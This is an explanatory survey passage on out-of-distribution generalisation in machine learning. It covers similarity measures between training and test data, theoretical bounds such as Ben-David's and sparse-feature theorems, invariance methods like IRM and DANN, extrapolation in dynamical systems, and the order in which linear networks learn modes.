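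Most of the conflict comes from what each team held constant. Chung and Kim keep the benchmark and change the training text. Yauney and colleagues keep the model and change the task, so differences in difficulty can hide any effect of distance. In their example, it is easy to tell whether a post comes from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but much harder to tell whether it was written before or after noon. The model did no better than chance on the second task, although the posts in both tasks were about equally close to its training data. Chung and Kim accept this point and warn against using cross-entropy to compare different benchmarks.

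The results for languages conflict more directly. When Yauney and colleagues translated the easy forum task, scores did fall as the divergence from the mostly English training data grew. Chung and Kim found no such pattern in their multilingual tests. This may be because the first result depends heavily on the gap between English and other languages, since Yauney and colleagues say that their measure can't rank the more distant languages finely. Chung and Kim compared only languages other than English. They also split text into words at the spaces, which doesn't work for Chinese.

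The two studies are therefore compatible for English. Word frequencies can help someone choose training text for a particular benchmark, but they can't show which of two benchmarks will be harder for a model.

### The nearest training example

An average over a whole benchmark may hide differences between its examples. Within the tasks Yauney and colleagues examined, questions the model answered correctly were no more similar to their closest training document than questions it got wrong, though the result for images was different.

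CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, does unusually well on sketches and paintings of everyday objects. Researchers had designed these tests to be out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web images used to train CLIP include many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, gave each test image t the score

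s(t) = the maximum over all training images x of cos(f(t), f(x)).

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that a CLIP model computes for an image, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest match in the training data had a cosine of 0.38, and about 69% of those with a near-duplicate there.

To test whether CLIP does well on sketches because its training data contains close matches to them, researchers trained it on about 200 million web images and ImageNet's own photographs. They then retrained it without the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photo was. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to get about 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches explain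 little of CLIP's advantage.

Some of the same researchers later challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They found that around 11 million drawings and other "renditions" had survived the filter. The filter would have removed a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image, but kept sketches of other animals. They then trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only the 57 million images that it confidently classified as photographs.

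CLIP trained on these photographs recognised 17.8% of renditions, compared with 39.6% when it trained on a random selection of images of the same size. Its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than with the random selection. Nearest-neighbour similarity did not capture the effect because it depends on a single training image, whereas CLIP had apparently learned to recognise drawings from pictures of many different things. Some ability carried over from photographs, since 17.8% is far better than guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same score.

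Both teams estimated similarity with versions of CLIP, the kind of network they were testing. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this by listing about 7 million short arithmetic programs. Their models received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers summarised each program as 32 numbers and measured the straight-line distance between these summaries. One set of numbers described a program's behaviour and another its structure. For example, "x" and "x + x − x" behave the same but have different structures.

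In the first experiment, the training and test programs came from the same set of 7 million, and only the sampling frequencies differed. The table shows the share of problems a model solved with one attempt.

| Training programs spread evenly over | Test spread over behaviour | Test spread over structure | Test spread over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
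| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

In the second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained the models on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of the space and tested them on the outer 20%, outside the support of the training data. New behaviour did not change the share solved, which was 13.1% both inside and outside the support. New structure reduced the share from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative fall of about 30%.

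A change in frequencies reduced one model's score by two thirds, a larger drop than leaving the support caused in any of the models. A test can therefore be hard even when the training data cover it. The boundary of the support is partly arbitrary here, since a program just outside the chosen radius can be very similar to one just inside.

Distance to the nearest training program also did not consistently predict which problems the models solved. After a shift, the solved problems were closer to the training data than the failed ones, but on the test spread over both behaviour and structure, the distances were almost the same. Distance alone can't show whether a network has memorised its examples, though Voigt and colleagues describe the models' successes as a kind of fuzzy retrieval. The models were small and wrote no intermediate reasoning.

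A test that sounds difficult is sometimes close to the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built over 700 tests, each by leaving every material of one kind out of the training data, such as all those that contain iron. The models mostly had to predict formation energy, the energy change when elements combine into a material. The researchers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

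On one database, the best model scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. Even a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. Li and colleagues examined how the models represented the materials and found that most tests fell in regions that the training data covered well. The tests with poor results were mainly outside those regions, and for those tests, more training data improved the results only slightly or made them worse.

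Iron can lie close to the training data even when that data contains no iron, because most of these models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, which place iron between its neighbours. A language model in the same study treated each element's symbol as a separate token, and it did worse than the other models on most of the left-out elements. Whether a test requires only interpolation can therefore depend on how the model represents its inputs.

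A model can also score poorly and still have learned something useful. The best model overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds when oxygen was missing from its training data, but its predictions still correlated at 0.9 with the true values. A simple correction could remove much of that error.

### Distance inside the model

Since familiarity depends on the model, some researchers measure distance with the model's own internal numbers. A traditional choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

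√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the list of numbers that the network computes for an input, μ is the average list for the training data, and Σ records how the numbers vary together. A deviation counts for more if it is in a direction in which the training examples hardly vary.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a small number of features chosen from thousands. They combined two signs of unfamiliar input into an "energy score":

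F = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first term is large when the error in the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ is large compared with s, the autoencoder's median error in training. In the second term, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active in 1% of training examples adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active in half of them adds nothing.

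In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on simple children's stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word of new stories, nearly 30% more features became active. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with the training data's scores. The measure is therefore better for comparing collections of text than for judging a single story.

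Adding typos to 5% of the words in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0% and that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-4o mini lost only another six points when the share of words with typos rose to 75%, so the loss in accuracy was far from proportional to the change in the text. Typos also activated more features in Llama.

Unlike the small model, Llama must have seen many typos in its training data, so these questions were unusual for it but not outside the support of its training distribution. The autoencoder for Llama learned from chatbot conversations, not Llama's pretraining data, so a high score could mean that the text was unfamiliar to the autoencoder rather than to Llama. The experiment also compares averages at different typo rates, so it doesn't show that the score can predict which questions Llama will get wrong.

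The energy score had almost no correlation with Mahalanobis distance or with the entropy of the model's predictions (an absolute value below 0.09 for both), so these scores can't all be good measures of the same thing. Yauney and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement between their measures for text. The energy score was still useful for choosing which typo-filled stories to fine-tune the small model on, and it worked better for this than either of the other two scores. Fine-tuning on the stories with the highest energy scores gave a loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on those with the lowest.

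### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. The flag does not show whether the model's answer is right, which is what its users usually want to know. A classifier can correctly label a blurred photo of a cat that the detector flags, and still mistake a terrier for a cat in an ordinary shelter photo that the detector does not flag.

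Suppose an image classifier mislabels 45 of 900 familiar photos (5%) and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones (20%). A perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar photos and none of the familiar ones. It would catch 20 of the 65 errors, and the classifier would have labelled the other 80 flagged photos correctly.

Some researchers have responded by changing what detectors are supposed to find. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from detecting new categories to detecting failures, in which misclassified examples count as out of distribution and correctly classified ones as in distribution. Detecting failures is a sensible goal for a safety system, but calling them out of distribution is confusing. Under this definition, the terrier photo is out of distribution even though it came from the same shelters as the training data. The term also can't explain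 why the model made an error, because it now means only that the model made one.

Lin and colleagues' own benchmark has a milder version of the problem. They look for objects that are incidental to a scene or have an unusual form, partly by selecting image-label pairs that existing models match poorly. Ten other vision-language models then did worse on these examples. This is good evidence that different models have trouble with the same images, but weaker evidence that distance from the training data is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to choose images by a distance that doesn't depend on how well any model handles them, and then compare error rates.

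## Deciding which differences between training and test data matter

A cat is just as easy to recognise if one corner of the photo is yellow instead of red. Such a difference can make two sets of photos easy to tell apart without making either harder to classify, which is one reason the distance between two distributions predicts errors unreliably. A guarantee of success on new data must consider the rule the classifier is supposed to learn as well as the two distributions.

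### The Ben-David bound

The standard guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of rules that training could produce, such as all the classifiers that a particular network can represent. For every rule h in H,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

Both errors are averages over a whole distribution, not over a sample. D is the largest value of

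|P_train(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_test(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

for any two rules h₁ and h₂ in H. It measures how much the rate at which two rules disagree can change between the distributions. (Papers usually write D as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.) λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule in H can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that reaches λ. On the test distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the test distribution than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. For example, if the training error is 3%, D is 10% and λ is 2%, the test error is at most 15%.

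Labelled training photos are enough to estimate the training error, and unlabelled photos from both distributions are enough to estimate D. Estimating λ usually requires some labelled test photos, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. If λ is large, perhaps because somebody swapped the labels in the test set, no rule in H does well on both distributions, so training on one is unlikely to produce a good classifier for the other.

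In the earlier example, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. If it is yellow in every test photo, the rule "go by the animal" is still right on both distributions, so λ is zero. But H also contains the rule that goes by the animal when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every test photo, so D is 1. The bound then shows only that the test error is at most 100%, which is true of any classifier.

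Aaronson and colleagues use this example to argue that the bound is too conservative when the distributions differ greatly in irrelevant ways. The bound is correct, since it applies to every rule in H and the pixel-dependent rule would get every test photo wrong. But it adds the same D for the sensible rule, so a better guarantee has to treat the two rules differently.

### The weight ratio

Aaronson and colleagues first consider shifts in which the test data contain little that was absent from training. They use the weight ratio, which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner introduced in 2012:

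ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P_train(E) / P_test(E) over all events E with P_test(E) ≥ ε.

An event is any set of photos, including the set that a classifier mislabels. Suppose that a tenth of the training photos and half of the test photos show outdoor scenes, and the distributions are otherwise alike. Outdoor photos are a fifth as common in training as in the test, so ρ is 0.2. A classifier that mislabels 5% of the test photos must mislabel at least 1% of the training distribution, so a large enough training set will almost certainly include photos that it mislabels.

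The theorem turns this into a number of examples. Assume that some rule in H labels everything correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that makes no mistakes on the training set has a test error of at most ε, provided that the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ C · V/(ερ) · log(1/(δερ)).

C is a constant, and V is the VC-dimension of H, the largest number of examples that the rules in H can label in every possible way. When the two distributions are the same, ρ is 1 and the theorem reduces to the classical one from the 1980s. In the outdoor example, the requirement is slightly more than five times as large.

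The ratio ignores events with a test probability below ε, so a little novelty in the test data doesn't reduce it to zero. If 1% of the test photos were taken at night and none of the training photos were, ρ is still about 0.81 with ε at 5%. But in the corner-pixel example, yellow-cornered photos make up the whole test distribution and none of the training distribution, so ρ is zero and no amount of training data is enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that the same is true of most cases that matter in practice.

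### Rules that depend on few features

The main theorem applies to such cases by dividing each example into n features. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let f be the true rule, h the learned rule, and A the set of features that either rule uses. If both are k-sparse, A contains at most 2k features. The theorem requires the training and test distributions to agree on the features in A, including how those features vary together. All other features can change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training.

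This works because the features in A are enough to determine whether h and f disagree on an example. If those features have the same distribution in training and test, h has the same error rate in both. What remains is to make that error rate small, and for this it is enough to have

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where d is the VC-dimension of the rules once someone has chosen which k features they use. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which features to choose, since there are at most nᵏ ways to choose them. This price is low. With k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term, from 69 to 138.

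The condition has to include the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. Suppose the true label is x₁, and the network learned x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. In training, x₂ was always 0.

| Data | x₁ | x₂ | True label: x₁ | Learned rule: x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
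| Test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned rule is always right in training but always wrong in the test, even if x₁ has the same distribution in both. The theorem gives no guarantee because the learned rule also uses x₂, whose distribution has changed. A network that used only x₁ would have the guarantee. Two networks with the same perfect training score can therefore generalise to different sets of test distributions, so the data and the task alone are not enough to tell which test distributions a network will generalise to.

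More varied data would remove the ambiguity. If x₂ were 1 in 1% of the training distribution, the XOR rule would fail on those examples, and a training set of 500 examples would have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one of them. This is a reason to vary a feature in training even if it seems irrelevant.

Two extensions make the theorem less strict. The distributions don't have to agree perfectly on the features in A. If the weight ratio for those features alone is at least r, the theorem still holds with rε in place of ε in the number of examples. The labels can also be noisy, or follow no sparse rule exactly. In that case, for a rule h with the lowest error on the training set,

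test error of h ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any k-sparse rule could reach, λ has the same meaning as in the Ben-David bound, and A now contains the features used by h and by the rule that reaches λ. With opt at 2%, λ at 5% and perfect agreement on A, the test error is at most 7% plus ε. The term D is gone, so a yellow pixel that neither rule uses no longer affects the bound.

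Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with census data from 2024. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using 80% of a sample of 81,451 Californians. They tested it on the other 20% and on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 features the classifier used. The accuracies below count both income groups equally.

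| Features used (average) | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Adding features beyond about 100 hardly changed accuracy in California but reduced it in Texas. Some of the added features had distributions that differed more between the states. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because the researchers compared features one at a time and nobody knows which ones the true rule uses. The penalty also limits the size of the weights as well as the number of features. Weakening it from its third-lowest to its lowest setting added only 30 features but lowered accuracy in Texas by more than five points, so large weights may explain much of the decline.

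### Choosing the features

The same theory offers an answer to Goodman's riddle of "green" and "grue". Each gem is described by two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to predict whether the gem is green (1) or blue (0). The ordinary rule is e, and the rival rule is e before a certain date and 1 − e afterwards. A preference for sparse rules selects the ordinary rule because it uses only e, while the rival also uses t.

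Goodman's reply also applies here. If we replace e with a feature that equals e before the date and 1 − e afterwards, the rival rule uses one feature and the ordinary rule needs two. Aaronson and colleagues accept that some choice must come first, and assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable for animals and perhaps for machines with sensors, but it takes for granted what Goodman questioned.

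A neural network's raw inputs are often a poor choice of features, even though they are the obvious one. Recognising a cat takes many pixels, so if the features are pixels, k is in the thousands. The theorem then requires all the relevant pixels to have the same joint distribution in training and test, which is unlikely for photos from two different shelters. The corner-pixel example is easy to analyse because it treats "the animal in the photo" as a single feature. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why transfer is possible than for certifying a particular image classifier.

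Aaronson and colleagues address part of the problem, the choice of coordinates. Whether the left half of a photo is brighter than the right half depends on two brightness values, but only through their difference. They call a rule a k-subspace junta if it depends on the inputs only through at most k weighted sums, such as this difference. The theorem still holds if the weighted sums that the true and learned rules use have the same distribution in the training and test data, and the data can differ arbitrarily in every other direction. Rotating the coordinates does not affect this version of the theorem.

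The extension needs much more data, because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. The bound on the VC-dimension grows in proportion to n rather than to log n, which is unavoidable for general directions. The function that maps the weighted sums to the label must also be fairly simple. If the label alternates between 0 and 1 along a single direction, adjusting that direction can fit any labels on suitable sets of points of any size, so the VC-dimension is infinite. Networks with common activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, avoid this problem.

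The subspace version doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. The change from e to the rival feature reverses after a date, so it isn't a rotation or any other linear change of coordinates.

### Invariance across environments

Invariance methods use the training data to find which features are reliable. They take several training sets for the same task, called environments, and look for what these have in common. Suppose that cats make up 90% of the animals photographed on sofas at one shelter and 60% at another. A classifier that relies on sofas would need different probabilities for each shelter, while one that relies on anatomy could use the same rule for both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, looks for a representation of the inputs on which a single classifier is best in every environment.

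The method can only reject a feature that behaves differently in different environments. If x₂ is 0 in all of them, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ make identical predictions, and both look invariant.

A related method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a representation from which a second network can't predict which environment an input came from. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) traces this idea to the Ben-David bound, where more similar distributions give a smaller D, but warns that the motivation is not entirely precise. Removing differences between environments can increase λ. If one shelter has mostly cats and the other mostly dogs, a representation with the same distribution in both must omit some of the information about species.

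In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark on which they compared fourteen methods across seven datasets, tuning each method with equal effort. Plain training, which pools all the environments and minimises the average loss, beat most of the methods designed for generalisation.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offered a possible explanation, which is that benchmarks mix two kinds of shift. They consider features z that don't determine the label, such as the background of a pet photo. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but are related to the labels differently. If p is the training distribution and q the test distribution, the definitions are

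diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over features found in only one distribution;

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over features found in both.

The inner sum runs over the labels y, and integrals replace the sums over z for continuous features. Both measures range from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all photos show a sofa and half a lawn, and cats make up 90% of sofa photos and 10% of lawn photos in training. Swapping the two percentages in the test data gives a correlation shift of 0.8 and a diversity shift of 0. If every test photo instead shows snow, which never occurred in training, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

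Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for existing datasets and found that most contain mainly one kind of shift. They then compared plain training with fifteen other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. The table shows some of the test accuracies. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training, but this correlation is reversed in the test data. CelebA contains images of faces, and NICO contains images of animals and vehicles in various settings.

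| Method | Diversity shift (average of four) | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx (evens out the loss across environments) | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| RSC (mutes the most predictive features) | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| DANN | 69.6% | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |

No method did consistently better than plain training on both kinds of shift. IRM doubled accuracy on Colored MNIST, which resembles the problem IRM was designed for, but it showed no clear advantage on the more realistic datasets. Ye and colleagues also helped the Colored MNIST result by using test data to choose the settings there, which a developer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. They connect the weak results to an earlier theoretical finding that IRM improves on plain training only if the test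 data are similar enough to the training data.

These results qualify the DomainBed finding. Some methods do help with a particular kind of shift, but a developer has to know which kind to expect. All of these experiments used small networks and few environments, so they are weak evidence about models trained on much more varied data.

### Whether the learned rule has to be exact

The guarantees so far allow a rule to be approximately right. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that this is not enough outside the training distribution. They claim that a model generalises there only if it computes something "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data, meaning that the parts of its computation correspond to the parts of the mechanism and combine in the same way for every possible input. For example, software that multiplies x by itself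 is equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, unlike a network that approximates the curve with short straight lines.

Simple functions provide the clearest evidence. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the training data it extends the last piece forever. When trained on x² between −3 and 3, it continues past 3 roughly along the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| almost perfectly because |x| consists of two straight pieces. Networks with GELU, a smoother activation function, also failed to extrapolate x². At x = 200, one predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

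A model can be exact in one respect and approximate in another. Rocha and colleagues trained a network to predict a quantity that depends only on the distance from a central point, and gave it that distance but not the direction. Its average error was 0.046 at directions absent from training but 4.88 at new distances, where an ordinary network's error was 2.42. They conclude that a prediction is limited by every fitted component used to compute it, but not by unused components.

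In another experiment, the target was sin(x² + y²), and the training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre. A program that searched through formulas found the exact one. Because the sine function repeats, the training data determined the answers for 56.3% of the test points between 2.2 and 4 units from the centre. On those points, the formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 4.43 for a group of neural networks. Those points were also farther from the training data, on average, than the points whose answers the data did not determine, so distance was a misleading guide to which answers the data determined. But when the sine function was not among the program's building blocks, the search returned a wrong formula.

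These experiments show that an exact rule is very useful, but the thesis is that only an exact rule works. Rocha and colleagues say that the thesis is not a theorem, and it is hard to reconcile with the sparse theorem. A rule with a 1% error rate on the relevant features keeps that error rate when every irrelevant feature takes a value never seen in training, so it generalises out of distribution in the usual sense without matching the mechanism exactly.

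A defender of the thesis could reply that the relevant features haven't changed, so the test is still in distribution for the part of the rule that is only approximate. The learned rule would be exact in how it treats the changed features, because it ignores them completely. This reply fits the distance-and-direction experiment well, but it weakens the thesis to a claim about the particular features that shift. One could also defend the thesis by counting only perfect answers as generalisation, but that makes it close to true by definition.

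Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) raise a different challenge in *Into the danger zone*. They study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. Many solutions of equations in physics and engineering depend on their inputs this way. The training inputs lie in a box with every variable between −1 and 1, and the test inputs can come from any distribution inside a suitable larger box, even a distribution wholly outside the training box.

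Their proof uses a number Δ, the largest factor by which the difference between two candidate functions can grow from the training data to the test region. Roughly, the test error is at most Δ times the training error, plus terms for how well the candidates can approximate the true function. For the two rules in the corner-pixel example, Δ would be infinite, since they agree on all the training data but disagree on the test data. For suitable sets of polynomials, Δ grows slowly enough that more data still reduces the error. In the Ben-David bound, by contrast, D is added to the training error and doesn't shrink with more data.

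Suppose a function of one variable is tested on the interval from −1.25 to 1.25. If the function is smooth enough, each additional degree of the fitted polynomial roughly halves the test error. But a degree-ten polynomial can also magnify small mistakes in the fit by a factor of up to about 10,000. For functions of many variables, Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is possible if the function depends more and more smoothly on the later variables. In one case, the test error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The same guarantee holds for neural networks specially constructed to imitate polynomials.

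Rocha and colleagues write that even a high-degree polynomial that fits the training data almost perfectly will diverge outside it. This is true far enough from the training data, but the new theorem shows that the error can shrink towards zero throughout a region larger than the training region, even though none of the polynomials used equals the target. They also say they would be proved wrong if generalisation kept improving with more data on a mechanism the model can't represent exactly. The theorem appears to describe such a case.

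The theorem's implications for networks in ordinary use are less clear. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are handcrafted and that holomorphy is a strong assumption. But in an experiment they report, a standard network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and its error outside the training range kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than its error inside that range.

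### A limit on extrapolation for dynamical systems

Networks that model physical systems are a middle case, because they match some of the mechanism's structure but not all of it. A dynamical system, such as a simple model of air currents, changes state over time according to fixed equations. Its behaviour can change abruptly when a control parameter, such as the strength of heating, passes a tipping point. Researchers would like to train a network on one side of the tipping point and predict what happens on the other.

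In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) investigated why such models fail. One reason, similar to the XOR case, is that an unrestricted network can let a control parameter affect all the interactions between variables, while in a real system it usually affects only a few. The training data don't rule out these extra effects, which may be too small to notice in training but grow as the parameter moves away from its training values.

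The researchers added a penalty that favours sparse effects and tested it on the Lorenz system, a model of convection. In the training data, the system always settled into a steady state. The model trained with the penalty predicted the change to chaotic motion at higher parameter values, while the model trained without it failed at the transition.

Another problem was that a single internal number controlled both where a steady state lies and how quickly the system moves towards or away from it. In real systems, this position and speed often change at different rates. Using a separate number for each let models of a chemical oscillator predict the start and later disappearance of its oscillations, although the training data contained neither.

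One error remains in models that predict the state in discrete steps, and Trede and colleagues derive a limit from it. Such a model describes how small deviations grow during one step with a matrix J₀ + lJ₁, where l is the model's internal version of the control parameter. This matrix changes in a straight line as l changes. In the real system the growth over one step curves, because it compounds during the step. The main missing term is approximately

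R(l) = ½(J₀ − I + lJ₁)²,

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The reliable range consists of the values of l for which the size of R(l) stays below a chosen tolerance.

With a single variable, suppose the model multiplies a deviation by 1 + 0.02l at each step, while the true factor is e^(0.02l). R(l) is then 0.0002l², and a tolerance of 0.005 gives a limit of l = 5. At that limit, the model's factor is 1.100 and the true factor is 1.105. At l = 10 they are 1.200 and 1.221, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

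Trede and colleagues' results support part of the exactness thesis, since the failures came from mismatches in structure and correcting those mismatches helped. But the corrected models are still approximations, and they predicted new behaviour over a limited range. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) reports similar success with another kind of network, which reconstructed unstable states that were not part of its training. It suggests a link to analytic functions, whose values on a short interval determine them elsewhere, but calls the relevance to finite training data conjectural.

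The limit is useful because one can calculate it from the trained model without any data from the new range, but it covers only one source of error. It assumes that the model has learned the straight-line part correctly and that the control parameter enters the true equations in a simple way. If either assumption is false, the model can fail well within the limit.

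## Finding which patterns a network learns first

Whether a guarantee applies to a network depends on which features its learned rule uses, and those features change during training. Networks tend to learn the strong patterns in their data before the weak ones. A half-trained network may have learned how animals differ from plants but not how a canary differs from a salmon. For one simple class of networks, we can calculate the order and timing of this learning from the data.

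### Splitting a dataset into modes

The table below adapts an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). A network receives an item's name and has to predict its properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
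| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties, and a strength, called the singular value. A mode's contribution to one cell is the product of its number for the item, its number for the property and its strength. The patterns of different modes are at right angles to each other, so no mode repeats what another contains. This table has four modes.

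| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The animal-or-plant mode is stronger than the bird-or-fish mode because it accounts for differences across all four items and six of the properties, while the other covers only flying and swimming in two items.

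### How fast each mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a two-layer linear network learns such modes. The network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no non-linearity in between. A single matrix could represent the same predictions but would learn them differently.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. For a mode of strength s, let a be the weight from its item pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its property pattern. The network's version of the mode then has strength u = ab, and its error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change lowers the error:

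τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The constant τ is larger when the training steps are smaller. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If both weights start small, they stay roughly equal, so a² + b² is about 2ab, or 2u. This gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. The time to grow from u₀ to u is

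t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at 0.01, the stronger one reaches 90% of its full strength at 1.02τ, when the weaker one is at 7%. The weaker one reaches 90% at 3.40τ. In a one-layer network, both would reach 90% after about 2.3τ. The order therefore comes from having two layers, because the growth of each layer's weight depends on the size of the other layer's weight.

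This order can make some predictions temporarily worse. Once the network has learned only the first mode of the table, it gives every item a score of 0.25 for flying, because one item in four flies. The second mode changes the score to 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants. Only the third mode separates the canary (1) from the salmon (0). While the network is learning the second mode, the salmon's score therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.5, further from the correct value of 0, even though the total error falls.

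More training doesn't always fix this. A network with two hidden units can represent only the two strongest modes, so it would keep giving salmon a score of 0.5 for flying. A later section applies modes to text and describes the truncated distribution left when the weakest modes are dropped.

Some works relax these strict assumptions. One of them, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, shows analytically that the input statistics also affect the strength at which each mode settles. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a non-linear network trained on the same kind of data, but warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), mathematicians have proved this kind of stepwise learning for linear networks and some two-layer non-linear ones. Proving it over the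 whole of training remains an open problem for deeper networks.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

The statistics of photographs also range from simple to complex. The simplest are means, such as the average brightness of each pixel in photos of cats. Covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve more pixels at once and carry much of the information about shapes.

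To find out which of these a network uses, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained one copy of a network on photographs from CIFAR-10 and another on artificial images. For each of the ten classes, the artificial images had the same means and covariances as the photographs but no other structure. When tested on real photographs, the two copies were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps. Training on images from two generative models, which also captured some higher-order statistics, worked as well as training on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps respectively.

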